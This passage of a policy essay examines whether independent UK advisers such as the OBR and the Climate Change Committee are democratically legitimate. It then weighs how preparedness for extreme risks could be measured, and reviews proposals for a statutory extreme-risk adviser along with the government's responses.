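An adviser can restrict politicians without giving them orders. Broadcasters and investors judge a Budget against the official forecast, so a party that wants to borrow more may drop the idea before voters hear about it. Merlo and Leung (2025), in *Is the Office for Budget Responsibility anti-democratic?*, argue that the way politicians use the OBR "may inadvertently constrain political imagination" and shift power towards unelected experts. The OBR also assesses only the government's policies, so an opposition party cannot get the same official backing for a rival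 plan.

Defenders answer that the OBR has no formal power. Prospect's *OBR technocrats can't prevent bad government behaviour* pointed out that the OBR's chair does not set the fiscal rules or punish a Chancellor for breaking them. City AM's *Don't like the OBR?* blamed chancellors for borrowing almost as much as their own rules allow. George Osborne had £80 billion of headroom in 2014, so a worse forecast hardly mattered to him, but Rachel Reeves had only £9.9 billion.

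This explains well why recent Budgets have depended so heavily on the forecast, but it doesn't help the opposition. Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office partly remedies this by costing opposition policies too, including the Coalition's plan to cut the Climate Change Authority's budget.

### One parliament's goals

In the Climate Change Act, MPs elected in 2005 set a target for 2050, and many of the people affected then will have been too young to vote for those MPs. In 2019, MPs raised the target to net zero without a formal vote. A later government elected on different priorities inherits the target and the carbon budgets, and risks losing in court over them.

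But no British parliament can bind the next one, and an ordinary majority can repeal the Act. It also had very broad support when it passed. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) records that 465 MPs voted for it in October 2008 and only five Conservatives voted against. That vote doesn't show what people want now, so the possibility of repeal is the better answer to the democratic objection. Repeal takes time, which is a disadvantage if the goal is wrong, but that delay is also the reason for having a statute when each government is tempted to postpone the work.

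### Values in technical advice

A dispute over the cost of net zero shows how a seemingly technical choice, such as the period over which to count costs, can involve a judgement about whose interests matter. In March 2025 Andrew Bowie, then a shadow energy minister, told the Commons that the plans would cost £319 billion over 15 years. According to Ward, Bowie apparently used the committee's own projections but stopped counting at 2040. The committee expected yearly savings to exceed yearly costs after that, reducing the total cost to £108 billion by 2050 and producing a net saving by 2055.

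Ward was right to object, because stopping at 2040 leaves out most of the savings. Still, a 75-year-old might reasonably care more about bills over the next 15 years than about savings in the 2050s, and no economic model can show that this is a mistake. A national total also does not show who pays.

The weight given to future people can be even harder to see, because an adviser could change it by altering one number in an appendix, the discount rate. Cutting that rate from 3.5 to 1.5 per cent raises the present value of £100 of damage avoided in thirty years from about £36 to about £64, nearly doubling the estimated benefit of protecting the next generation.

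Advisers can answer much of this objection by publishing their results under several assumptions. The Climate Change Act also requires ministers to consider the economy, the public finances and fuel poverty when they set a carbon budget. But the Climate Change Committee recommends a single figure, and ministers have nearly always accepted it, so few voters see the judgements behind it.

### Someone to blame

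The fourth complaint is that blurred responsibility benefits ministers as well as experts. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has described how central banks can stand in for "elected governments tempted to pass the buck". Liz Truss made a similar argument about the OBR in July 2024, when Reeves was giving it a stronger role. "She wants to make no decisions about the economy," Truss said of Reeves (Wilde, 2024).

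A minister who says that the forecast left no choice is hard to hold to account, and voters cannot remove the forecaster. An outspoken adviser can help by contradicting the minister, as Richard Hughes did when he said that Reeves could have met her fiscal rules without her 2025 welfare cuts. Comply or explain normally requires ministers to give reasons only when they reject advice, so those who accept it can present the decision as somebody else's. A statute could also require them to explain why they accepted advice, so that they would have to defend the policy as their own.

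For extreme risks, ministers would be most tempted to shift blame to the independent adviser after a disaster. If their pandemic plan had failed, they could point out that the adviser had approved it.

### Tucker's tests

In a lecture on his book *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018) argued that "too much government power lies in unelected hands". The book sets conditions that a task should meet before a legislature gives it to an agency insulated from day-to-day politics. The table simplifies the main conditions and applies them to two advisers.

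| Tucker's condition | Climate Change Committee | Extreme-risk adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature can state a clear goal | Yes, net zero by 2050 | Only if Parliament defines adequate preparation |
| Public preferences are fairly stable | Less so since the main parties split | Probably on avoiding mass deaths, much less clearly on the price |
| Governments struggle to keep their commitments | Yes | Yes, because the cost comes long before any benefit |
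| The available tools work | Mostly | For spare transformers, yes; for an unknown disease, partly |
| The agency need not make big choices about values or who gains and loses | No | No |
| Legislators can oversee the agency | Yes, through select committees | Partly, because few MPs could read the secret material |

Tucker wrote these conditions for bodies that exercise power, such as central banks and regulators, so they do not strictly apply to an adviser. Tucker's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* also urged legislators to consider how far each agency is insulated from ministers and the legislature. A body whose advice ministers can reject needs less justification than one that sets interest rates.

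The conditions still help decide which powers an adviser should not have. Both bodies fail the condition on values, which is a good reason to leave the decisions with ministers. But the commitment problem is a reason to protect the adviser's independence. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* notes that Tucker does not always want less insulation from politics. He thought politicians might have too much influence over agencies that keep the financial system resilient, a task that resembles preparing for a pandemic.

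### The case against the Office for Budget Responsibility

Nick Macpherson, a former head of the Treasury, described the consensus of the early 1990s to the think tank behind the Future Governance Forum's *Safety in numbers*: governments should leave some decisions to technocrats "because you'll get better outcomes". Truss rejects this view. When Labour first proposed to strengthen the OBR in 2023, she said it "beggars belief" that anyone would try to solve problems with "even more powers for quangos", as STV News' *Labour pledges new OBR powers to avoid another Truss mini-budget* reported. (A quango is a public body that ministers do not run directly.)

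Liz Truss's mini-budget is weak evidence for her case against the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), because investors did much more than the OBR to end it. Rachel Reeves strengthened the OBR's role in 2024, but it still cannot veto tax cuts.

Others share Truss's criticism. The economist Paul Ormerod, who wants to abolish the OBR, argued in *Spring Statement* that vital economic decisions belong to politicians. Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, said he was giving "serious thought" to scrapping the OBR, according to Vibe 107.6's *Nigel Farage giving serious thought to scrapping OBR*. He complained that it was "effectively dictating to elected politicians" and left chancellors "beholden to it". James Murray, a Treasury minister, replied that Farage would damage the economy with "a Liz Truss plan on steroids", but this warning about markets did not address Farage's complaint about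 democracy.

### The pledge to repeal the Climate Change Act

On 2 October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the Climate Change Act and abolish the Climate Change Committee. In their campaign brief, *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025), they argued that the Act raises energy bills and drives industry abroad while other countries fail to follow Britain's example. They also objected that the Act counts only emissions within the UK, so closing a chemicals factory helps to meet the target even if Britain then imports the same chemicals.

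The constitutional case was that the Act leaves energy policy "in the hands of a quango" that is not accountable for growth or energy prices, and that it lets campaigners obstruct the government in court. A Conservative government would replace the Act with a strategy for cheap energy but stay in the Paris Agreement.

Ward, of the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, answered that the committee advises on policy but does not dictate it. He cited an OBR estimate that reaching net zero would cost a net £116 billion between 2025 and 2050, or about £4.5 billion a year. He also pointed out that emissions in 2024 were below 1990 levels in every other G7 country except Canada, although the American cut was only 4.9 per cent.

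He is right about the committee's powers. Ministers have rejected its advice on flying, for example, without breaching the Act. The cost estimate is less likely to persuade a sceptic, because the OBR based it on the committee's own pathway to net zero. The party's point about the factory is a fair criticism of how the Act measures success, but Parliament could correct that weakness without abolishing the adviser.

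The party's examples only weakly support its complaint about courts. It cited challenges to the HS2 railway, a third runway at Heathrow and the government's roads strategy, all of which eventually failed, though they may have caused delay and expense. It left out the two High Court cases that the government lost under the Act, both over plans that Conservative ministers had approved.

The party's distrust of unelected experts is also fairly new. When David Cameron led it in opposition, he wanted independent experts to set the climate targets themselves, and the Labour government refused. In the 2025 brief, the Conservatives attacked Reform UK's deputy leader over a cost figure that the OBR disputed, so they relied on one independent adviser while promising to abolish another. Theresa May, the Conservative Prime Minister who introduced the net zero target, called the repeal plan a "retrograde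 step".

Bowie then arranged to put repeal before the Commons. The UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) lists his motion for 2 September 2026. The procedure gives a backbench MP ten minutes to argue for a new bill, and such bills seldom become law. Two days before the listed date, however, Kemi Badenoch made Bowie shadow energy secretary, in a reshuffle covered by LBC's *Kemi Badenoch sacks senior Tories in major shake-up*.

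Heylings, the Liberal Democrats' climate spokesperson, wrote in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy* that news broke on the eve of the debate that the Conservatives had dropped the motion. Heylings did not know whether the reason was protocol or a change of heart. Protocol seems more likely, because the procedure is meant for backbenchers and the party did not drop its pledge. *Conservative Party reshuffle* (Holder, 2026) described Bowie as about to lead the party's campaign against the Act.

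Reform UK has promised to "ditch net-zero", so two parties on the right now oppose the target. Fewer than a fifth of British voters put climate and the environment among their top three issues, according to a former government adviser quoted in The Week's *Are Burnham's climate credentials up to scratch?*. That polling suggests a party might lose few votes over repeal, but it does not show that voters want repeal or what they think of the committee.

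### Adviser or target?

The Conservatives seem to object mainly to the target. Only one of their brief's six criticisms of the Act, and one of its five promises, is chiefly about the Climate Change Committee. The rest mostly concern legal targets, costs and court cases. Eastern Eye's *Why has 'net zero' become such a political headache for Britain?* reports that in September 2026 the House of Commons Energy Security and Net Zero Committee called the phrase "net zero" a "lightning rod" for opposition. The MPs wanted the government to drop the phrase but keep the target. Australia's government likewise tried to abolish its Climate Change Authority as part of a campaign against the carbon price.

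The OBR sets no target and may not recommend policies, yet Truss and Farage attack the body itself. They complain that its forecast limits decisions that a Chancellor wants to make now. In each of these cases, critics probably object to whatever appears to stop them from doing what they want, whether that is a law or a forecast. This comparison rests on a few prominent attacks, so it is only a rough guide.

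An extreme-risk adviser that only published reports would probably attract little hostility, and ministers could easily ignore it. It would meet opposition once its findings required higher taxes, costly backup power or stricter rules for laboratories.

### Leaving the choice to voters

An adviser can estimate how many lives a precaution would save and what it would cost, but it has no special authority to say how much more the public should pay to prevent deaths in a catastrophe than to prevent the same number of deaths elsewhere. Suppose a stockpile costs £500 million a year and would prevent 50,000 deaths in a pandemic that has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. On average it saves 500 lives a year, at £1 million each. If hospitals could use the same money to save 600 lives every year, they would save more lives on average, but many people would accept saving somewhat fewer to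 avoid a catastrophe that killed tens of thousands at once.

The adviser could instead publish a range of options. For protective equipment, these might be supplies to last four, eight or twelve weeks, with the cost and likely deaths under each. Ministers would propose one and MPs would vote on it. Ministers might choose the cheapest option and claim expert approval, so the adviser should say which dangers each option leaves uncovered.

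MPs already vote on carbon budgets, but they approved the seventh without a full plan for meeting it. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, had wanted Parliament to debate such plans. A vote on preparedness should include the first year's funding, because MPs could otherwise easily approve twelve weeks of supplies and leave a later government to buy them.

Citizens' assemblies could show what people would accept after hearing the evidence. In 2020, Climate Assembly UK brought together 108 people selected by lottery to reflect the population, and asked them how the country should reach net zero. A similar group could consider how much to spend preparing for an unlikely disaster, or who should get electricity first in a long blackout. Its members would have no electoral mandate, though, and could not see secret assessments. Their answers might also change a good deal after a real pandemic,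 so the assembly should inform the vote in Parliament rather than replace it.

Parliament could also review the adviser's mandate once after each general election, which would give new MPs a say in goals they inherited. The mandate should continue unless they vote to change it, because under a sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless Parliament renews it, a hostile government could close the adviser by doing nothing. A few years without a disaster would be little evidence for or against the adviser, so MPs should ask whether it had found weaknesses in the plans and whether ministers had fixed them.

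## Measuring preparedness without a target

To tell MPs whether the country is better prepared than it was at the last election, an adviser needs a published measure against which to judge the government's performance. The Climate Change Committee has a very good one for emissions, because each carbon budget is a legal cap in a single unit and officials publish total emissions every year. A tonne saved by a heat pump counts the same as a tonne saved by an electric car, so the committee can add up the effects of very different policies.

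Extreme risks offer no similar target. Parliament can't set a legal limit on solar storms, and nobody can add a stock of masks to a stock of spare transformers. An adviser could convert both stocks into expected deaths avoided, but only by assuming how likely a pandemic and a blackout are, and a few decades of experience can hardly confirm or refute those assumptions.

### Thirty quiet years

Suppose critics think a certain disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, while ministers claim that their precautions have cut the chance to 0.5 per cent. The probability of thirty years passing without the disaster is about 74 per cent (0.99³⁰) if the critics are right and about 86 per cent (0.995³⁰) if the ministers are. Thirty quiet years would therefore favour the ministers' figure by only about 1.16 to 1. Someone who at first thought both figures equally likely should then give the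 ministers' figure about a 54 per cent chance of being right.

The odds would reach 20 to 1 only after *n* years without the disaster, where (0.995/0.99)ⁿ = 20, so *n* is about 595. Even if the ministers were right, the country would have only about a 5 per cent chance of going that long without it.

A disaster in exactly one of the thirty years wouldn't settle the argument either, because the odds would favour the critics by only about 1.7 to 1. Looking at many risks together helps somewhat. Twenty independent risks of this size would produce, on average, about six disasters in thirty years at the higher rate and three at the lower. But a country shouldn't have to live through several catastrophes to find out whether its precautions work, so an adviser has to measure the precautions themselves and explain why they should work.

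### Adaptation, where the committee has no number

The committee's work on adapting to a warmer climate is the best available test of how well an adviser can measure preparedness without a target. The adviser and the Act are the same as for emissions, but the goal is not numerical. Hodgkin and Rutter report in *The Climate Change Committee analysis is clear* that Parliament gave the committee this role during the passage of the bill, against the government's wishes. Every two years the committee reports on the National Adaptation Programme, the government's five-year plan, and ministers must reply.

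The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in adapting to climate change* (2025) assessed 46 outcomes that a well-adapted country would need, such as reliable railways and buildings that don't overheat. It gave each outcome one score for delivery and another for the government's policies and plans. The delivery score depends on whether performance on indicators, such as leakage from water pipes, has reached a high level and which way it is moving. In the 2023 round, an outcome got the top score for planning only if nearly all the required policy milestones were in place, according to Water Magazine's *Striking lack of climate preparation from Government, warns Climate Change Committee* (2023).

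| Score | Meaning for delivery | Outcomes, delivery | Outcomes, policies and plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Most indicators are at a high level and steady or improving | 0 | 3 |
| Partial | Most are below a high level but improving | 6 | 15 |
| Limited | Most are below a high level with mixed progress, or at a high level but getting worse | 19 | 18 |
| Insufficient | Most are below a high level and stagnant or getting worse | 12 | 9 |
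| Unable to evaluate | Little or no data | 9 | 1 |

The three outcomes with good plans concerned the railways, the main roads and the disclosure of climate risks by financial institutions. All three scored only "limited" for delivery, so an adviser that judged plans alone would have given ministers too much credit.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a "high level". Where the government or an industry has set a target, the committee uses it. Only six of the indicators had a formal target, so for the rest the committee's members had to decide for themselves what was good enough. In one of the report's clearest judgements, the committee lowered its delivery score for the water system because companies were reducing leakage too slowly to meet their own target. Without that target, the committee would have had to argue about how quickly leakage needed to fall.

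Some scores also rose for reasons that had little to do with safety. Three delivery scores had improved since 2023 on a like-for-like basis, all for managing how networks depend on one another. The evidence was a new round of reports from infrastructure operators to the government. The reports suggest that operators understand the problem better and in some cases have begun to manage it, but they are weak evidence that fewer failures would spread between networks. Farming moved from "unable to evaluate" to "limited" because new data had become available.

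The Climate Change Committee could not score overheating in buildings because nobody regularly collects national figures on measures to keep them cool. A year later, its *British way of life under threat from heat, flooding and drought* estimated that 92 per cent of homes were likely to overheat by 2050. The committee could model the danger without being able to tell whether the country was getting better at dealing with it.

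Even without a target, the committee has criticised the government. Baroness Brown, who chairs its adaptation work, complained that the government had "done nothing" so far to improve resilience, according to BBC News' *Government not taking climate seriously*. The committee's ratings in words were enough to support a headline, but ministers can dispute a rating of "limited" much more easily than a missed carbon budget.

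### Waiting for objectives until 2028

The committee's first request in 2025 was that the government write clear adaptation objectives that year, so that departments could derive numerical targets from them. The UK Government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee 2023 report to Parliament* records that in 2023 the committee had already asked for interim targets on nature.

Ministers wanted to decide first what climate the country should prepare for, and the environment department, Defra, asked the committee for its view. On 15 October the committee replied that the objectives should at least cover the weather extremes expected with about 2°C of global warming, according to Envirotec's *CCC calls on government to urgently raise ambition levels in UK climate adaptation* (2025). Two weeks later, ministers said in the UK Government's *Government response to the Climate Change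 Committee 2025 adaptation progress report* (2025) that they were considering this advice, and promised measurable objectives in the next adaptation programme, due in 2028.

The order of work is sensible, since a flood wall's height depends on which flood it should stop. But the present programme, which began in 2023, will probably end without the measures the committee asked for. An adviser without a legal target depends on ministers to set the standard by which it will judge them, and they have little reason to set it quickly.

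In May 2026 the committee stopped waiting for targets and proposed its own. Its report *A Well-Adapted UK* is part of the independent assessment that informs the government's next climate risk assessment, due in 2027. It contains 21 objectives, according to the committee's monitoring framework (Climate Change Committee, 2026), and 39 proposed targets, according to Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2026). For example, schools should keep indoor temperatures between 16°C and 25°C by 2050, and all emergency services should have the equipment to deal with any weather by 2030. The committee estimated that its whole package would cost about £11 billion a year from public and private sources. Without further adaptation, it expected damage of £60 billion to £260 billion a year by 2050.

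The committee will monitor progress against the government's targets where they exist and its own proposed targets where they do not. This gives it something definite to measure, but ministers don't have to accept the proposed targets and can say they never agreed to them. Deciding how hot a classroom may become is also partly a political choice about money. Hodgkin and Rutter welcomed the targets as a "helpful leg up" for the government. Emma Reynolds, the environment secretary, promised only to consider the recommendations carefully.

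AtkinsRealis and Climate Sense, consultants who worked on the assessment, concluded in their *Review of adaptation targets and indicators* (2026) that robust targets are rare in Britain, particularly outside regulated sectors such as water and energy. Most available indicators track actions or risks, so they only partly show whether the country is approaching its goal.

In 2024, Germany became the first country to adopt measurable climate adaptation targets, after two years of work with ministries, interest groups and citizens, according to Lonsdale, Thomas and Brooks (2026) in *International review of setting and monitoring climate change adaptation targets*. They wrote the review to help Scotland, whose adaptation plan has indicators but no numerical targets.

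Lonsdale and colleagues warn that it is often impossible to prove that a particular measure reduced losses. They recommend combining long-term goals with near-term targets for delivery. For example, a government can produce flood maps this year, which should help planners make better decisions about where to build and eventually leave fewer properties at high risk. Even if that last step takes decades, an adviser can check the maps and the planning decisions sooner, provided somebody has explained why each step should lead to the next.

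### Capabilities and standards

A capability target states what a country should be able to do and how quickly. The best-known example is the 100 Days Mission, which Britain promoted when it chaired the G7 in 2021. The aim is to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. One advantage is that a country can practise parts of it, such as starting up a factory, without a pandemic.

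The measured time to a vaccine depends on when the count starts. Britain authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but 307 days after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. Choosing the later date makes the measured time 19 days shorter, even though the vaccine arrived no sooner. A government could also improve its result by practising on a virus for which scientists already have a promising vaccine, or by ending the count at approval, when most people are still waiting for a dose.

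Resilience standards apply the same idea to services. In 2020 the National Infrastructure Commission proposed that ministers publish such standards for infrastructure every five years. According to ICE, the government's ten-year infrastructure strategy includes a review of the existing standards by the end of 2026, followed by new or updated ones where needed.

Britain already has one such standard for a total failure of the electricity grid. A rule the government set in 2021 requires the grid operator to be able, by the end of 2026, to restore 60 per cent of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand nationally within five days. This is much more useful than a promise to be "resilient". But the operator can't switch off the whole grid to check, so its evidence has to come from models and partial tests. Ministers can also make any standard easy to meet by setting it at the level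 companies already reach. A percentage standard also doesn't specify who can be left out. If 95 per cent of hospitals must keep their power for a week, the rule doesn't say which hospitals make up the other 5 per cent.

### Stress tests and exercises

In a stress test, an organisation works out how it would cope with a specified shock. The UK Government says Ofgem, the energy regulator, is introducing such tests for climate risks. The committee, however, had asked for a standard set of extreme weather events that every sector would use. In response, ministers described their risk register and Resilience Action Plan but did not commit to common tests. If each company chooses its own events, nobody can compare the results, and a company can choose events it knows it will survive.

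A common test can also be too easy. In July 2010 European supervisors tested 91 banks, and seven failed. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but by the end of November the Irish government had needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The supervisors had an interest in a reassuring result, as would a government testing its own hospitals. An adviser should therefore choose the scenario, or at least publish an opinion on it before the test.

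Exercises test people as well as plans. Exercise Pegasus was the largest simulation of a pandemic in British history and involved every government department, according to the UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025). On three days between 18 September and 30 October 2025, participants dealt with the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new disease. The organisers chose an enterovirus from a fictional island, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The choice was good because Britain's previous pandemic strategy, from 2011, was about influenza.

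The health department led the exercise, so it was largely testing its own arrangements. Participants who know the dates can also clear their diaries and read the plan the night before. Organisers could reduce this problem by keeping some shocks secret or by calling staff in without warning.

A poor result puts pressure on ministers only if people hear about it. The government did not publish its report on Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for pandemic influenza, until October 2020. In the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), it promises to publish findings from its largest exercises unless it has a good reason not to, such as national security, but publication may take up to a year. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the final phase of Exercise Pegasus, on recovery, would take place that summer and that the report would be published in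 the winter (Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus*). People outside government would therefore learn the full results of the first phases more than a year after they ended.

Ministers used the early findings in the UK Government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), published in March. Its mission for England is to protect health by "progressively improving" the country's capabilities by 2030. Almost any improvement would satisfy that wording. The government also plans a large exercise every year from 2026 to 2030. If each one covers a different emergency, no one will be able to tell whether performance on any of them has improved, so it would be worth repeating at least one.

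### Forecasts

An adviser could also track whether experts' estimates of the chance of a disaster fall, but those estimates depend on which experts it asks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group, ran a tournament on the chance that some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median specialist put it at 20 per cent, while the median "superforecaster", someone with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, put it at 9 per cent. A government that wanted to look safer could therefore halve the estimate by having superforecasters replace the specialists, even if the risk had not changed.

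Track records can't resolve disagreements between forecasters about rare events, because their scores will be almost the same. The usual scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and what happened. After a year without the event, a forecaster who had said 1 per cent would get a penalty of 0.0001, and one who had said 0.5 per cent a penalty of 0.000025. Forecasts are more useful for intermediate questions that will soon be answered, such as whether a new laboratory will open on time or how many days a hospital's generators will run in next month's test.

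### Two attempts at something better

The National Security Risk Assessment mostly estimates how likely and how damaging particular scenarios are. By June 2025 the Cabinet Office had begun work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot of a different method that would consider both the impact of a wider range of scenarios and the country's ability to respond to them. This seems promising because hospitals need spare staff and working communications in many kinds of emergency, and officials could measure both without agreeing on which disaster will come next. But they might count capacity that exists only on paper, or count the same nurses for both a pandemic and a chemical attack that might happen during it.

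The Cabinet Office also planned a full assessment of response capabilities for January and February 2026, using "red teams", groups assigned to find flaws in a plan. The assessment should catch some of the double counting. But in describing the work, the Cabinet Office did not promise to publish the results, and Parliament can't use an unpublished assessment to measure preparedness.

In March 2026 the public accounts committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, called on the Welsh Government to adopt clear performance indicators for emergency planning, backed by independently substantiated evidence (Cambrian News, 2026). Mark Isherwood, the committee's chair, accepted that Wales might be better prepared than before Covid-19 but said that "preparedness built on self-assessment alone is not enough".

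The choice of indicators would matter a great deal. Fire and ambulance services told the same committee that they were struggling to serve four local resilience forums and numerous subgroups, which caused delays and duplication. Counting meetings would make these services look very well prepared. The time an ambulance service took to put extra crews on the road in an unannounced test would be harder to manipulate.

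### Rare disasters that already have numbers

Some laws and regulators set numerical standards for very rare events. After a flood in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, Dutch engineers proposed that sea defences along the most populated part of the coast should withstand a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any year. Dutch law now sets a standard for each stretch of the main flood defences, with stricter standards where a flood would do more harm. By 2050, nobody living behind these defences should face a yearly chance of more than 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood.

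Britain's nuclear regulator has a target for accidents that would kill 100 people or more. The yearly chance at any one site should be no higher than 1 in 100,000, and ideally below 1 in 10 million. These figures are guides for its inspectors, while the law requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Insurers in Britain and the European Union must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

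Engineers could not wait 10,000 years to test the Dutch figure, so they extrapolate from tide records and calculate how a dyke of a given height and material would fail. Nuclear engineers estimate the probability of an accident from the failure rates of a plant's parts. If a cooling pump and its backup each fail once in every 100 times they are needed, both should fail once in 10,000. Insurance regulators have data on past losses and supervise many firms. If 100 independent insurers each just met the 1-in-200 rule, the chance that at least one would exhaust its capital in a given year would be about 39 per cent, so a regulator would soon notice if the rule were far too weak.

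The calculations can still go badly wrong. If the same flood could disable both the pump and its backup, multiplying their failure rates greatly understates the chance of losing both. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power supply, and the tsunami that followed disabled most of the backup generators. An insurer can similarly lower the capital it needs by assuming that its losses won't all arrive at once.

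Blackouts are the extreme risk best suited to this kind of calculation, because engineers know the parts of a grid and can test many of them. A new pandemic is much harder to assess this way, since there are few past cases and the next virus may behave unlike earlier ones. Terrorists and hostile states are harder still, because they can look for whatever the calculation left out.

Parliament could choose how severe an emergency to prepare for without knowing how likely it is, as the climate committee did with 2°C of warming. It could require enough protective equipment for twelve weeks of a disease that spreads as fast as measles, and inspectors could count the stock. The figure would be partly arbitrary, and ministers might neglect diseases that spread more slowly but last longer, so the adviser would have to vary the test and recommend a new figure from time to time.

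A nuclear regulator's enforcement powers would be harder to copy. The regulator can shut down a reactor, but if ministers fell short on protective equipment, the adviser could only publish the shortfall, unless ministers also had a legal duty to meet the figure.

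## Proposals for an extreme-risk adviser and the government's answers

British ministers agree that preparations for the worst emergencies need independent assessment, but they have repeatedly declined to create a statutory body to do it. In July 2025 they promised panels of outside experts instead. The panels were due to start work in April 2026, but by that July the government had reported only a pilot.

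### An institute, an office and a statutory body

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, published a costed plan during the pandemic, *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach* (Ord, 2021). He proposed eight new units in government departments to manage extreme risks such as engineered diseases, grid failure and dangerous AI systems. A Chief Risk Officer would hold the units to account. A National Extreme Risk Institute, legally separate from government, would audit the system and advise the officer.

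Ord put the total cost at £8.26 million a year. The three lines of defence would cost £4.12 million, and the Chief Risk Officer would get the other £4.14 million to pay for the first improvements. The institute would have 13 staff, including academics, former civil servants and support staff. That is fewer than two people for each of the eight fields, while the Climate Change Committee has about 65 staff for one subject. An institute this small could question a department's assumptions but would probably have to hire outside specialists to test a plan properly.

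The institute could also raise its own funds, which would give it some protection from the Treasury, but donors have their own views about which risks matter. Ord's estimates show how much such views could affect the institute's work. He put the chance of an engineered pandemic destroying humanity's long-term future within a century at about 1 in 30, and of a natural one doing so at about 1 in 10,000. An institute that accepted those figures would spend little time on natural outbreaks, although the last pandemic plan failed against a virus that few people would call an existential threat.

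In Ord's scheme, the institute would send its recommendations to the Chief Risk Officer, whose job would include implementing them. The officer would also report to an oversight committee chaired by the institute's head. The institute would therefore have an ally inside government with a duty to act. But if the Treasury refused to fund a recommendation, no minister would have to explain the refusal in public.

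In December 2021 the House of Lords committee on risk planning proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, headed by a Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would produce independent analysis of the country's preparedness, set resilience standards and carry out audits, according to Wired-Gov. This proposal combines two jobs that Ord kept apart. If the government's risk chief also ran the audits, the office would sometimes have to judge its own work.

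The following year, the Institute for Government suggested a body like the Climate Change Committee or the OBR, but did not say which to copy. The choice matters because the Climate Change Committee recommends policies and the OBR is not allowed to. James Ginns, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, told a parliamentary committee that someone outside the responsible department should oversee its work on each risk, and that independent experts accountable to Parliament should scrutinise both the department and its overseer. He thought this would make departments more likely to act and to get the money to do so. He may be too optimistic, since the Climate Change Committee already reports to Parliament and ministers have still rejected much of its advice.

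The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, made the most prominent proposal in July 2024. Its Recommendation 10, reproduced in the UK government response, asked for a statutory body to do four things:

1. Advise the UK and devolved governments on planning for whole-system civil emergencies, which affect every part of government and society.
2. Consult voluntary organisations and directors of public health on protecting vulnerable people.
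3. Assess how well prepared the whole country is.
4. Recommend the capacity and capabilities it will need.

The inquiry wanted a temporary, non-statutory version within 12 months, so that work could begin before Parliament passed a law.

Recommendation 10 does not mention a duty on ministers to reply, but Recommendation 8 partly supplies one. Under it, each of the four governments would report to its own legislature at least every three years, listing the recommendations it had received, whether it had accepted or rejected them, and its progress on those it had accepted. The reports would also compare the cost of reducing each risk with the cost of tolerating it. This duty doesn't explicitly require reasons for each rejection. It is also slow, since a government could receive a critical assessment and lose office before its next report was due.

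| Proposal | Main job | Independence | What the government would owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Extreme Risk Institute, 2021 | Audit, and advise the Chief Risk Officer | Separate legal entity that can raise funds | The Chief Risk Officer implements its advice |
| Office for Preparedness and Resilience, 2021 | Analyse preparedness, set standards, audit | Headed by a Government Chief Risk Officer | Nothing specified in the headline recommendation |
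| Institute for Government, 2022 | Scrutinise preparedness from outside | Like the Climate Change Committee or the OBR | Depends on which body it copies |
| Ginns | Scrutinise departments and those who oversee them | Experts accountable to Parliament | Nothing specified |
| Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024 | Advise, consult, assess and recommend | Statutory | A report at least every three years on recommendations accepted and rejected |

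None of these headline proposals contains an explicit comply-or-explain duty. The Institute for Government's comes closest, because a body modelled closely on the OBR would carry over the Treasury's duty to use the forecasts or explain why not. The others mostly ask for better advice. Leaving out this duty is a serious omission, because the government knew about the danger of a pandemic before Covid-19 and failed to prepare for it, and ministers who can leave advice unanswered could easily do the same again.

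### From refusal to expert panels

In its 2022 reply to the Lords committee, the UK Government agreed with "the spirit" of the report, accepted many of its recommendations and promised to consider others. In a Lords debate in January 2023, Lord Browne of Ladyton, a member of the committee, asked whether ministers had considered a body like the Climate Change Committee (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023). He thought it would help Parliament test the annual resilience statement that the government had just promised.

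The minister replied that the government had "not chosen to establish a new body", but was taking steps to address the spirit of the recommendations by strengthening the centre of government and changing its culture (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023). Neither step would give Lord Browne the outside assessment he wanted.

The new Labour government was more sympathetic in January 2025, calling independent strategic advice and assessment "an essential component" of the system, but it wanted more time to decide what form this should take. It also hoped that its planned "Hillsborough Law", which would place a legal duty of candour on public servants, would make public bodies more open about their failures. Such a duty could help an adviser get honest answers, but someone would still need to question public bodies before a disaster.

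In its decision of 8 July 2025, the Cabinet Office agreed that the country needed more independent scrutiny, partly to guard against groupthink, but did not consider a new statutory body necessary. The inquiry's deadline for a temporary body had passed by the end of that month.

In the same update that rejected the adviser, the Cabinet Office marked Recommendation 8 as closed because ministers already make a yearly statement to Parliament on risk and resilience. That is more often than the inquiry asked for, but the government described the statement as an overview of risks, performance and current work. It did not promise to list the recommendations it had rejected, as the inquiry had proposed.

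### How the panels should work

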